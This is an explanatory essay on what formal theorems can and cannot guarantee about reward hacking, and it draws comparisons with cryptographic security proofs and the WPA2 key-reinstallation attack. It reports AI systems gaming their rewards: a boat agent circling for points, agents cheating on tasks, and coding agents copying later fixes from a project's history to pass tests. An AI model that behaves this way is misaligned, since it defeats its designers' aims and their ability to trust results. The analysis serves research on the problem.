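# What a Formal Guarantee Against Reward Hacking Could and Could Not Promise

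## Reward hacking, formal guarantees and security proofs

An AI system is reward hacking when it scores well on the reward it is trained to maximise but does badly at what its designers wanted. This happens mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Designers can rarely express what they want as a number, so they train on something easier to measure, called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the number that would capture what they want, if anybody could compute it.

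The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the racing. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a while, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. According to DeepMind (2020), the points for targets changed which *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, was optimal. On that reading, the learning algorithm worked as intended, and a stronger one would only have made the agent circle more reliably.

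The problem persists ten years later. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the average rate over 25 scenarios is 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, all models of November 2026. Designers also cannot count on greater capability to solve the problem, since *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) found mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often.

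A *formal guarantee* is a theorem that covers every case in a class defined in advance, including cases nobody has tried. This makes it attractive, because a test only measures how often a system fails in the situations somebody thought to test. Most of the difficulty is in defining the class. Cryptographers have worked with such theorems since the early 1980s and have seen attackers break systems whose proofs contained no error, so their experience is useful to anyone judging a theorem about reward hacking.

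### Policies, visit counts and value

Proving something about an agent requires a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, builds the MDP from six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution I over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and stochastic otherwise. The policy's value, J(π), is the expected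 discounted sum of rewards from following π.

There is a second way to compute the value, and much of the theory rests on it. Let F(s, a) be the number of times that the agent can expect to be in state s and take action a, where an occurrence at step t counts as γ to the power t. These numbers are the policy's *visit counts*. Each occurrence earns R(s, a), discounted by the same factor. So instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can group them by state and action. Each pair contributes R(s, a) × F(s, a), and the total is

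J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a) = ⟨R, F⟩,

where the angle brackets abbreviate the sum. The reward function appears on one side of the product and everything about the policy on the other. With the reward held fixed, the value is linear in the visit counts.

A simplified version of the boat race, with invented numbers, illustrates this. The boat starts at a fork. If it races, it finishes the course and stays finished. If it circles, it returns to the fork one step later. The discount factor is 0.9. The proxy reward gives 5 points for racing, 1 point for each circle and nothing after the finish. The true reward gives 1 point for racing and 0 for anything else. A boat that circles for ever has a visit count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

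| Policy at the fork | Visit count, race | Visit count, circle | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Always circle | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Race with probability 1/11 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The policy in the last row has visit counts halfway between those of the other two, and both its values are also halfway between theirs. The values are linear in the visit counts but not in the action probabilities. If the boat's direction is chosen by a fair coin toss at every visit to the fork, its visit counts are both about 0.91 and its proxy value is about 5.5, far from the midpoint.

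Because of the identity one can picture policies as points in a space with one axis for each pair of state and action, and every reward function as a direction in that space. Two rewards disagree about two policies when the step from one policy to the other goes forward along one direction and backward along the other. (Visit counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10. Dividing them by that total turns them into a probability distribution, the *occupancy measure*, which many papers use instead.)

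In so small a model one can also repair the reward and prove that the repair works. The boat is at the fork either because it has just started or because it circled one step earlier, so the visit counts obey

F(race) + F(circle) = 1 + 0.9 × F(circle),

and therefore F(circle) = 10 × (1 − F(race)). If racing pays r points, the proxy value is r × F(race) + F(circle), which simplifies to 10 + (r − 10) × F(race). The true value is F(race). At r = 5 the two run in opposite directions, and every gain in proxy value is a loss in true value. At r = 11 the proxy value is 10 + F(race), and whatever raises one raises the other. No policy whatever can hack the repaired reward.

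This is a complete formal guarantee, but it is fragile. With a discount factor of 0.95, endless circling is worth 20 points, so 11 points for racing are no longer enough. They would also be too few at the old discount factor if there were a second lagoon worth 2 points a lap, and the proof could not reveal this because the model contains no second lagoon. The model also leaves out collisions. In an MDP, the reward depends on the current state and action (a reward that also depends on the next state can be reduced to this form by averaging), so a theorem can account for something the designers care about only if it is part of the state.

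### Security proofs by reduction

Cryptographers face the corresponding problem with attackers. They cannot list every program that someone might write to break an encryption scheme, and with few exceptions they cannot prove outright that no such program exists. Instead, a *security proof* shows the weaker result that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard.

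An early encryption scheme by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali illustrates this. It encrypts one bit, a 0 or a 1, at a time. The receiver picks two large secret primes and publishes their product N. A number is a square modulo N if some square number leaves it as the remainder when divided by N. Anyone who knows the primes can tell squares from non-squares. Anyone else can rule out some non-squares with a quick test, but only half of the numbers that pass are squares, and nobody has published a fast method for picking them out on an ordinary computer without the primes. The receiver also publishes one non-square y that passes the test. To encrypt a 0, the sender transmits a random square. To encrypt a 1, the sender multiplies a random square by y and transmits the result, which is also a non-square that passes the test.

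Whether this scheme is "secure" has no answer until someone defines the word, and cryptographers define it through a game:

1. A referee draws the primes and publishes N and y.
2. The attacker, which may be any program with a feasible running time, studies N and y and encrypts as many bits of its own as it likes.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin, encrypts the resulting bit and hands over the encrypted bit (the ciphertext).
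4. The attacker guesses the bit.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The attacker's *advantage* is how far its chance of success exceeds one half. The scheme is secure in this sense if every feasible attacker has a negligible advantage.

Suppose that some program guesses the encrypted bit correctly 60 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.1. To find out whether a number z that passes the quick test is a square, you can give z to the program as though it were a ciphertext. A random square looks exactly like an encrypted 0, and a random non-square of the permitted sort looks exactly like an encrypted 1, so a guess about the bit is also a guess about whether z is a square. One such guess is weak evidence, but multiplying z by a random square gives a fresh number that is a square only if z is. You can therefore run the program on many such numbers, compare its guesses with those for known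 squares and known non-squares, and become nearly certain about z. This way of turning an attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem is called a *reduction*, and it shows that no feasible attack exists if the problem has no feasible solution.

The theorem can remain true even when the encryption fails, because its "if" covers the rules of the game and the property being tested as well as the hard problem. Nobody has proved that telling squares from non-squares is hard, and anybody who could factor N, as a large quantum computer would, could do it at once. If the rules let the attacker ask the receiver to decrypt other ciphertexts, it can multiply the ciphertext it wants to read by a random square and ask for the result, which is a different ciphertext of the same bit. This gives it the maximum advantage without any progress on the hard problem. The game also tests only whether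 an attacker can learn the bit. An attacker can flip the bit without learning it by multiplying the ciphertext by y, and so could reverse a bank's encrypted instruction to "pay" or "do not pay". An attacker could also time the receiver's computer as it decrypts, which is a side channel that the game doesn't include.

### The four parts of a guarantee

The boat calculation and the encryption proof both specify an object, a property claimed for that object, the policies or attackers the claim covers, and the assumptions behind it.

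| | Encryption proof | Repaired boat reward |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The Goldwasser–Micali scheme | The proxy reward (11 points for racing, 1 for a circle) together with the true reward |
| Property | The advantage in guessing an encrypted bit is negligible | The two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders |
| Covers | Every program with a feasible running time that sees the public key and one ciphertext | Every policy, including stochastic policies and policies with a memory |
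| Assumptions | Telling squares from non-squares modulo N is infeasible; senders and receivers draw their random numbers properly | The fork offers two choices with fixed results; the discount factor is 0.9; only finishing matters |

Two rewards with the property in the right-hand column form an *unhackable pair*. Skalse and colleagues prove theorems about such pairs in MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Their results depend largely on the third entry, the set of policies, because a finite set can allow unhackable pairs that the set of all stochastic policies rules out. They make no assumption about the path training takes from one policy to the next. They ask whether the rewards disagree on any two policies in the set, much as a cryptographer asks whether any attacker exists.

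Security proofs differ from reward hacking guarantees in two ways. An encryption proof has to assume a limit on the attacker's computing power, because anybody with unlimited time can factor N. The boat calculation and the theorems of Skalse and colleagues require no such limit. However, cryptographers seldom have as much trouble stating what they want to guarantee. They can write down "the attacker cannot guess the bit" in full, but the true reward stands for whatever the designers want, and in most applications nobody has written that down. A theorem can hold for every possible true reward, but if it holds only for those that meet some condition, somebody has to argue that the designers' actual wishes meet it.

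The object in the first row can also be a training set-up or the code that computes the reward, rather than a pair of rewards. A guarantee about a training set-up might bound how much true reward training can lose if it penalises departures from a trusted *base policy*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of the proxy reward for present-day language models: a model trained to predict human preferences, another AI system that acts as judge, and a program such as a set of software tests or a checker for mathematical answers. One can hope to prove, say, that such a program reports a pass only if every test ran and succeeded. A proof about the code that runs a learned judge can show that the computer evaluates the network correctly, but not that the network's scores are any good.

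Even if a test program is proven flawless, the proof covers only the program, not how an agent passes its tests. Developers train coding agents by rewarding them for passing a test suite, and Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that on hard problems nearly every model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, for example by searching the project's history for the later fix. If an agent finds that fix and copies it, the copy passes every test and the theorem about the test program still holds. The copying is reward hacking if the true reward is for an agent that can repair software nobody has repaired yet, but not if it is only for working software.

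## Which definition of reward hacking the theorem uses

For many years most Wi-Fi networks have relied on a security protocol called WPA2. A device joining such a network first exchanges four messages with the router, a "4-way handshake" that has to give both sides a secret key and assure each that the other is genuine. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan et al., 2005) gave a formal proof that it does. Twelve years later, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed how to read traffic on WPA2 networks without the password, and the attack did not depend on any mistake in the proof.

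Both sides start with a shared secret, such as the network password. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe an exchange that, slightly simplified, runs like this:

1. The router sends a fresh random number.
2. The device picks a random number of its own, computes a session key from the two numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number to the router.
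3. The router computes the same key and sends a message that only somebody with the key could have written.
4. The device *installs* the key, which means that it gets ready to encrypt data with it, and sends a confirmation.

The device encrypts each packet of data with the session key and a packet number, which starts at 0 when the device installs the key. It computes a string of random-looking bits from the key and the number, then combines that string with the data. The same key and number always give the same string, so an attacker who can guess what one packet contains can recover the string and use it to read any other packet encrypted with the same key and number.

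Vanhoef's attacker sits between the device and the router and blocks the confirmation in step 4. Without that confirmation, the router treats its last message as lost and sends it again, as the standard provides. The device then installs the same key a second time, which resets the packet numbering to 0, so the next packets reuse old numbers.

The attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side, so the properties that the proof covered still hold. But the proof did not model key installation, so it did not guarantee that a device installs each key only once. The encryption also had a security proof, but as Vanhoef pointed out, nobody had proved that the combination was secure.

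It was also hard to tell whether a repair worked. In 2018 Vanhoef and Frank Piessens bypassed the first set of countermeasures, including one that the standards body had adopted. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that treats deriving a key and installing it as separate events, and that lets the attacker exploit a repeated packet number. Without countermeasures, the attacks appear in the model. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with certain countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake still authenticates both sides.

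Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for quite different things. If a theorem states that reward hacking is unavoidable, this may mean that two rewards disagree about some pair of policies, that an agent falls short of an ideal, or only that people and machines would need too long to reach agreement.

### Hackable pairs and the cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

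J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Both inequalities are strict, so a pair of rewards can be unhackable even if one gives the same value to two policies that the other values differently. A reward that gives every policy the same value is therefore unhackable with respect to any other reward, but it is useless for training, and the paper calls it *trivial*. Two rewards that rank all the policies in the same order are *equivalent*, and they are unhackable because no change of policy can raise one and lower the other. Neither case is interesting, so the question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

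The paper's example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the proxy reward leaves out the kitchen and is [1, 1, 0]. If the robot must pick a fixed plan, it has eight options.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
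| Bedroom | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 3 |

Neither column decreases from top to bottom, so a plan with a higher proxy value never has a lower true value, and the pair is unhackable. A small change can make the pair hackable. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom and becomes [1, 0, 0], the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much.

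A proxy can also ignore some differences in how much the rooms are worth without becoming hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which omissions are safe, so in general one has to compare all the sets of rooms.

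If the robot can also randomize which rooms it cleans, the pair [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable, even though the house and the two rewards are unchanged. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward by half a point and lowers the true reward by half a point.

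### Theorem 1

The coin-tossing robot is an instance of a general result. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an *open set*. Roughly, the set must include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies, so any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable on that set.

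Suppose that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable for agents with a memory. Some policy must then be the best under both rewards, since otherwise a best policy for one and a best policy for the other would form a hack. For the same reason, some policy is the worst under both. An agent with a memory can toss a weighted coin once, before its first step, and then follow the best policy with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily under either reward. Any other policy therefore has the same value as the mixture with some p = α under the first reward, and the same value as the mixture with some p = β under the second. If α were smaller than β, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher value than the policy under the first reward and a lower value under the second, which is a hack. The same argument rules out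 α larger than β. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

An agent without a memory has to toss again each time it returns to a state, like the boat at the fork, so it cannot mix policies in this way. For such agents the proof works directly with visit counts, in three steps:

1. Take a policy that gives every action some chance. Small changes in its action probabilities can move its visit counts in every direction that the environment permits, so the visit counts of the neighbouring policies fill a small ball around its own.
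2. Value is linear in visit counts, so under each reward the points of the ball that have the same value as the centre form a flat slice through it. If the two slices differ, they cross and cut the ball into four wedges. In one wedge the first value is higher than at the centre and the second is lower, which is a hack. The slices of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide, with the higher values on the same side.
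3. The step from any policy to any other, however long, has a shrunken copy that fits inside the ball. Because of linearity, a reward that counts the copy as a gain counts the full step as a gain too. The two rewards agree inside the ball, so they agree everywhere.

This leaves very little freedom in choosing a proxy, because its value has to be a positive multiple of the true value plus a constant. The repaired boat reward met this condition, but the boat was an unusually easy case. It has only one choice to make, so its visit counts lie on a single line, and the value of any reward can only rise with more racing, fall with more racing or stay the same. The robot's policies vary in three directions. If the owner values all rooms equally, an unhackable proxy has to give exactly the same reward for each room.

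Theorem 1 applies unchanged to two restricted sets of policies that training is more likely to produce. The first is the set of nearly optimal policies, since a good learning algorithm should end up with a high proxy reward. The second is the set of almost deterministic policies, since many algorithms settle on these, with a little random exploration left over. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem covers both sets because each contains an open set.

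In the robot's case, neither restriction makes the damage much smaller. A robot that cleans all three rooms on 99 days out of 100 and skips the bedroom on the remaining day has a proxy value of 1.99, just below the maximum of 2, and a true value of 2.99. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom every day but never the kitchen has a proxy value of 2 and a true value of 2. Both policies are within 0.01 of the best possible proxy value, and both follow one plan at least 99 percent of the time. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.99.

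### What a finite set of policies allows

For a finite set of policies, however, Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues says that every true reward forms an unhackable pair with some proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided the policies' visit counts vary enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that these counts must not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite while avoiding trivial rewards. At some point, the preference between two policies must reverse. Just before it does, the two policies are tied, and the reward at that point is the proxy.

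The robot's proxy comes from starting at [1, 1, 1] and lowering the reward for the kitchen. Over the eight fixed plans, no problem arises until that reward reaches 0, where a clean kitchen and a dirty one earn the same. Below 0, the robot earns more by leaving the kitchen dirty. The kitchen reward can also rise as far as 2, beyond which cleaning the kitchen alone would earn more than cleaning the attic and the bedroom together.

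How useful this freedom is depends on how many policies there are. Suppose the robot may clean each room with a probability that is a multiple of one tenth, or of one hundredth. The set of policies is still finite, and if the other two rooms pay 1 each, we can work out which payments for the kitchen keep the pair unhackable.

| Probabilities the robot may use | Safe payments for the kitchen |
|---|---|
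| 0 or 1 (the eight fixed plans) | 0 to 2 |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Any | Exactly 1 |

Theorem 2 may apply to every real system, because a neural network stored with a fixed number of bits can represent only finitely many policies. But it would offer little reassurance for a large network, whose policies lie so close together that the safe proxies can be almost indistinguishable from the true reward. Designers who want to use the theorem have to restrict the available policies to a short list of distinct behaviours.

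### How much a hackable pair matters

Much of Theorem 1's strength comes from its strict definition of hackability, which Skalse and colleagues themselves describe as "arguably too strict". A proxy that gives 0.999 for the kitchen is hackable under this definition. Yet a robot that raises this proxy can never lose more than 0.001 of true reward, because the two values never differ by more than that. With a proxy that gives nothing for the kitchen, the robot can lose almost a full point. The definition counts both proxies as hackable, along with one that rewards the robot for making a mess. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could count a disagreement only if the true values of the two policies differ by more than some threshold ε. With a threshold of 0.001, the first proxy would no longer count as hackable, but the other two still would.

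The definition also treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, although they play different roles in training. It counts policies with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward, which training will rarely come across. The paper's example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy makes the two reward functions hackable but harms nobody. Considering only changes that raise the proxy wouldn't remove the symmetry, because any two policies that make the reward functions hackable can be ordered so that moving from the first to the second raises the proxy. A measure of how likely training is to visit the two policies in that order would help. Simple policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward do deserve attention, because training may find them early. Designers who see good results at that stage may trust the proxy and keep optimising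 it until the true reward falls.

Hacking cannot happen with an unhackable pair, but it may or may not happen with a hackable one. Skalse and colleagues cite a study of hand-built, imperfect proxies in nine settings, which found reward hacking in five. Such proxies are almost certain to be hackable in the sense of Theorem 1, so the theorem does not distinguish those five settings from the other four. It does rule out arguing that a simplified reward is safe to optimise without limit merely because it leaves out only unimportant things, unless the argument also restricts the policies or specifies how much loss is acceptable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict the policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward at all.

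### Hacking as falling short of an ideal

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, announce a result that sounds much stronger. They describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", whatever the training method. Their model comes from economics, where Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees shift their effort towards the tasks that an employer can measure. In the new version the employee is an AI agent and the employer is its designer. The paper starts from five axioms:

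1. The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions, N in all, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation captures only K of them, and K is smaller than N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
5. As the agent receives more tools, the number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools, because tools can work well or badly together.

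The main theorem, Proposition 1, needs only the first four. It also needs an assumption about behaviour that is not among the axioms. Let w be the value that the designers place on a unit of some quality, and r the reward that the evaluation pays for it. The agent behaves as though a unit were worth

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures that quality, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

The number λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designers' aims. At 0 the agent would want exactly what the designers want, and at 1 it would care only about its score. More effort on a quality always improves it, but with diminishing returns. The paper compares the agent's choice with the *first-best*, which is the way of using the same amount of effort that the designers would value most.

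By Proposition 1, the agent spends no more effort than the first-best on any unmeasured quality, its overall division of effort differs from the first-best, and its work is therefore worth less. The ratio of the agent's weight to the designers' weight is 1 − λ for an unmeasured quality and higher for a measured one, because r is positive. When the agent divides its effort optimally, the last bit of effort on each quality brings the same return by the agent's own weights. If it spent more than the first-best on an unmeasured quality, its return there would be low. To bring the other returns down to the same level, it would have to spend more than the first-best on every other quality as well, which would take more effort than it has.

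A small case gives an idea of the size of the effect. There are two qualities, which the designers value at 1 each, and the evaluation measures the first and pays 1 for it. Quality is the square root of effort, the total effort is 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then weighs the measured quality at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and the unmeasured one at 0.5. With square roots, the best division of effort is in proportion to the squares of the weights, here 1 to 0.25, so the agent spends 0.8 on the measured quality and 0.2 on the other. To the designers the result is worth √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342. An even split would have been worth 2 × √0.5 = 1.414. The loss is about 5 percent, and it varies a great deal with λ:

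| λ | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 23% |

The theorem applies equally to all three rows. In this paper, "inevitable" means that the agent falls short of the ideal by some amount, even if only a thousandth. It does not mean that training made anything worse. Suppose that an untrained agent spends only 0.1 on each quality, which gives a true value of 0.63. If training turns it into the agent in the middle row, its true value more than doubles. The trained agent is hacking its reward by the standard of Proposition 1, but not under a definition that compares it with the policy it had before training. If the agent had instead started from the even split, training would have raised the measured quality from 0.71 to 0.89 but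 lowered the true value from 1.414 to 1.342, which is reward hacking by either standard.

The word "inevitable" also depends on a technical condition, that the first bit of effort on any quality brings an enormous return. This holds when quality is the square root of effort. Without the condition, the agent's work can be worth as much as the first-best, although Wang and Huang state that it is always worth less. Suppose that quality is the natural logarithm of 1 plus effort, that the designers value the measured quality at 10 and the other at 1, and that total effort is 1. The first-best then puts all the effort into the measured quality, and so does the agent, for any λ.

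The theorem's predictions about particular qualities also need care. Wang and Huang define a quality's *distortion index* as the ratio of the agent's weight on it to the designers' weight, and recommend computing it before deployment. According to their corollary, the agent spends too little effort on a measured quality if its index is below 1. In the small case with λ = 0.5, suppose the evaluation's reward for the measured quality is 0.8 instead of 1. The index falls to 0.9, yet the agent still spends 0.76 on that quality, well above the ideal of 0.5. Comparing an index with 1 can mislead because total effort is fixed, so the agent's allocation depends on how the qualities' indices compare with each other.

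The fifth axiom leads to a second theorem, about agents with many tools. If one in ten pairs of tools interacts, the axiom's formula gives at least 14.5 dimensions of quality for 10 tools, 595 for 100 tools and about 51,000 for 1,000 tools. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool would therefore cover 69 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools, 17 percent with 100 and 2 percent with 1,000. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the resources devoted to evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They conclude that hacking becomes more and more severe, citing Proposition 1 for the claim that distortion increases as coverage falls.

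Proposition 1 does not include this claim, and the small case shows that it can't be true in general. If λ stays at 0.5 and all values and payments stay at 1, but there are many qualities and the evaluation measures a share x of them, the agent achieves (1 + x)/√(1 + 3x) of the ideal value. The loss is largest, at 5.7 percent, when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, and it shrinks to zero as coverage approaches zero. Each measured quality still gets four times as much effort as each unmeasured one, but there are too few measured qualities to draw much effort away from the rest. If the payment for each measured quality instead rose as coverage fell, the loss could grow towards 100 percent. To judge how bad the hacking will be, a developer who gives an agent more tools therefore needs to know how strongly the evaluation rewards the qualities it measures, as well as how many it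 measures.

### Hacking as failure to agree

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of communication. A human, Alice, and a robot, Rob, face a task that can be in any of D states. A function f gives each state a score between 0 and 1, and the two want to estimate that score. They begin with different information, and possibly with different *priors*, that is, different opinions about how likely each state was to begin with. They take turns sending messages, for example their current estimates, and each learns from what the other sends. They count as aligned once

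P( |Alice's estimate of f − Rob's estimate of f| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ,

which means that their estimates are very likely to be close. The general version has N agents and M tasks, each with its own function, and the agents have to agree on all of them.

The theorems concern how many messages the agents need to reach that point. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that if two agents share a prior, this number depends on ε and δ but not on D. Nayebi drops the shared prior because even two people rarely have one. For two agents and one task, the number of messages in the general protocol then grows in proportion to D, plus a term of order 1/(ε²δ²). D is usually enormous. A task that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

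There are also lower bounds that apply to every protocol. In the worst case, the agents have to exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε), even if they have unlimited computing power. Agents with limited computing power, which learn about the states by sampling them, can need resources exponential in D if rare states matter. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because no feasible amount of sampling covers every rare state where something could go wrong.

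In each task, Alice and Rob share a single function f and differ only in what they know and expect. The criterion includes no proxy reward or policy. If Rob has seen dirt under the carpet and Alice has not, their estimates of how clean the house is will probably differ, which violates the criterion. If neither has looked, they may agree that the house is spotless, which satisfies it. A disagreement also doesn't imply that Rob will do anything, harmful or not. So "inevitable" means that no procedure can guarantee agreement on every task of a given size with feasible resources. The result describes the hardest tasks of that size, and particular tasks may be far easier.

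For this reason, the bounds and Theorem 1 can lead to opposite conclusions. The three-room house has only eight states, one for each combination of clean and dirty rooms. Agreement about them takes little communication, so the lower bounds present no obstacle, but a robot that tosses coins can still hack the proxy [1, 1, 0]. In an environment with 10³⁰ states, by contrast, designers might happen to write a proxy that equals the true reward. The pair would then be unhackable on any set of policies, even if Alice and Rob could never finish comparing their estimates.

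## Guarantees that hold close to a trusted policy

Skalse and colleagues showed that almost every useful proxy is hackable if the agent can choose any stochastic policy. But developers usually start from a policy that already behaves tolerably, such as a language model trained to imitate good answers. They can then try to prove the more modest claim that training on the proxy will not leave them worse off than this base policy did.

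*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) supplies definitions for proving such a guarantee. A proxy reward is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a correlation coefficient of r, with r above 0, over state-action pairs drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does this.

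The definition reflects how designers choose proxies with familiar behaviour in mind. In one of the paper's examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The true reward is for short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving. But a self-driving car that optimises average speed stops permanently on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars, while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.

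A proxy can be highly correlated with the true reward and still be unsafe. In the boat race, suppose the base policy races with probability 0.9 whenever the boat is at the fork. Because this policy seldom circles and both rewards are 0 after the finish, the true reward has a correlation of 0.998 with the original proxy, which gives 5 points for racing. The policy that maximizes the proxy still circles forever, and the true value falls from 0.99 to 0.

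### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.1, limits how far the true value can fall, given how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It measures the move by the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = average of (μ_new / μ_base − 1),

where μ is the occupancy measure and the average runs over the states and actions that the new policy visits. The divergence is 0 if the two policies behave alike, and infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. Let the *gain* in a reward be the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, in units of that reward's standard deviation σ under the base policy. Then

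true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Put both rewards in standard units under the base policy (mean 0, variance 1), and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that does not follow the true reward. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
2. The new policy can raise the average of this remainder only by visiting some states and actions more often and others less. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average cannot rise by more than the remainder's standard deviation times √χ², which is √((1 − r²) χ²).
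3. The proxy gain equals r times the true gain plus the rise in the remainder. Subtracting the largest possible rise and dividing by r gives the bound.

The same inequality, applied to the proxy itself, shows that the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². So the bound is positive only if the new policy's proxy gain is more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of the largest gain possible at its distance from the base policy. That fraction is 14 percent for r = 0.99, 44 percent for r = 0.9 and 87 percent for r = 0.5. For the boat that always circles, χ² is 90 and the largest possible gain is 9.5. Even with a correlation of 0.998, the policy would need a proxy gain above 0.66 for the bound to be positive, and its actual gain is 0.33.

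The bound is 0 for the base policy. A training method that maximised the bound would therefore never end with a policy whose bound is below 0, and so could not hack the proxy. However, it might not improve on the base policy either. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed one environment in which no policy has a positive bound, even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, and another in which the policy with the highest bound is the best policy under the true reward.

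### A worked example

Suppose a language model writes a single answer to each question, and the proxy scores of its answers follow a normal distribution. The new policy draws answers from this model but keeps only those in the top fraction q by proxy score. Each answer it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so χ² = 1/q − 1.

| Share of answers kept | Proxy gain | Largest possible gain, √χ² | Guaranteed true gain at r = 0.9 | Correlation needed for any guaranteed gain |
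|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 1.400 | 2 | +0.59 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 3 | +0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 9.95 | none (−1.86) | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 3.367 | 31.6 | none (−11.6) | 0.994 |

Stricter selection keeps raising the proxy score, but the guarantee is largest when the policy keeps about a fifth of the answers, and it disappears when the policy keeps just below 4 percent. With r = 0.5, no cut-off gives a guarantee. A policy that favours high scores less sharply can have one, but of at most about 0.17σ.

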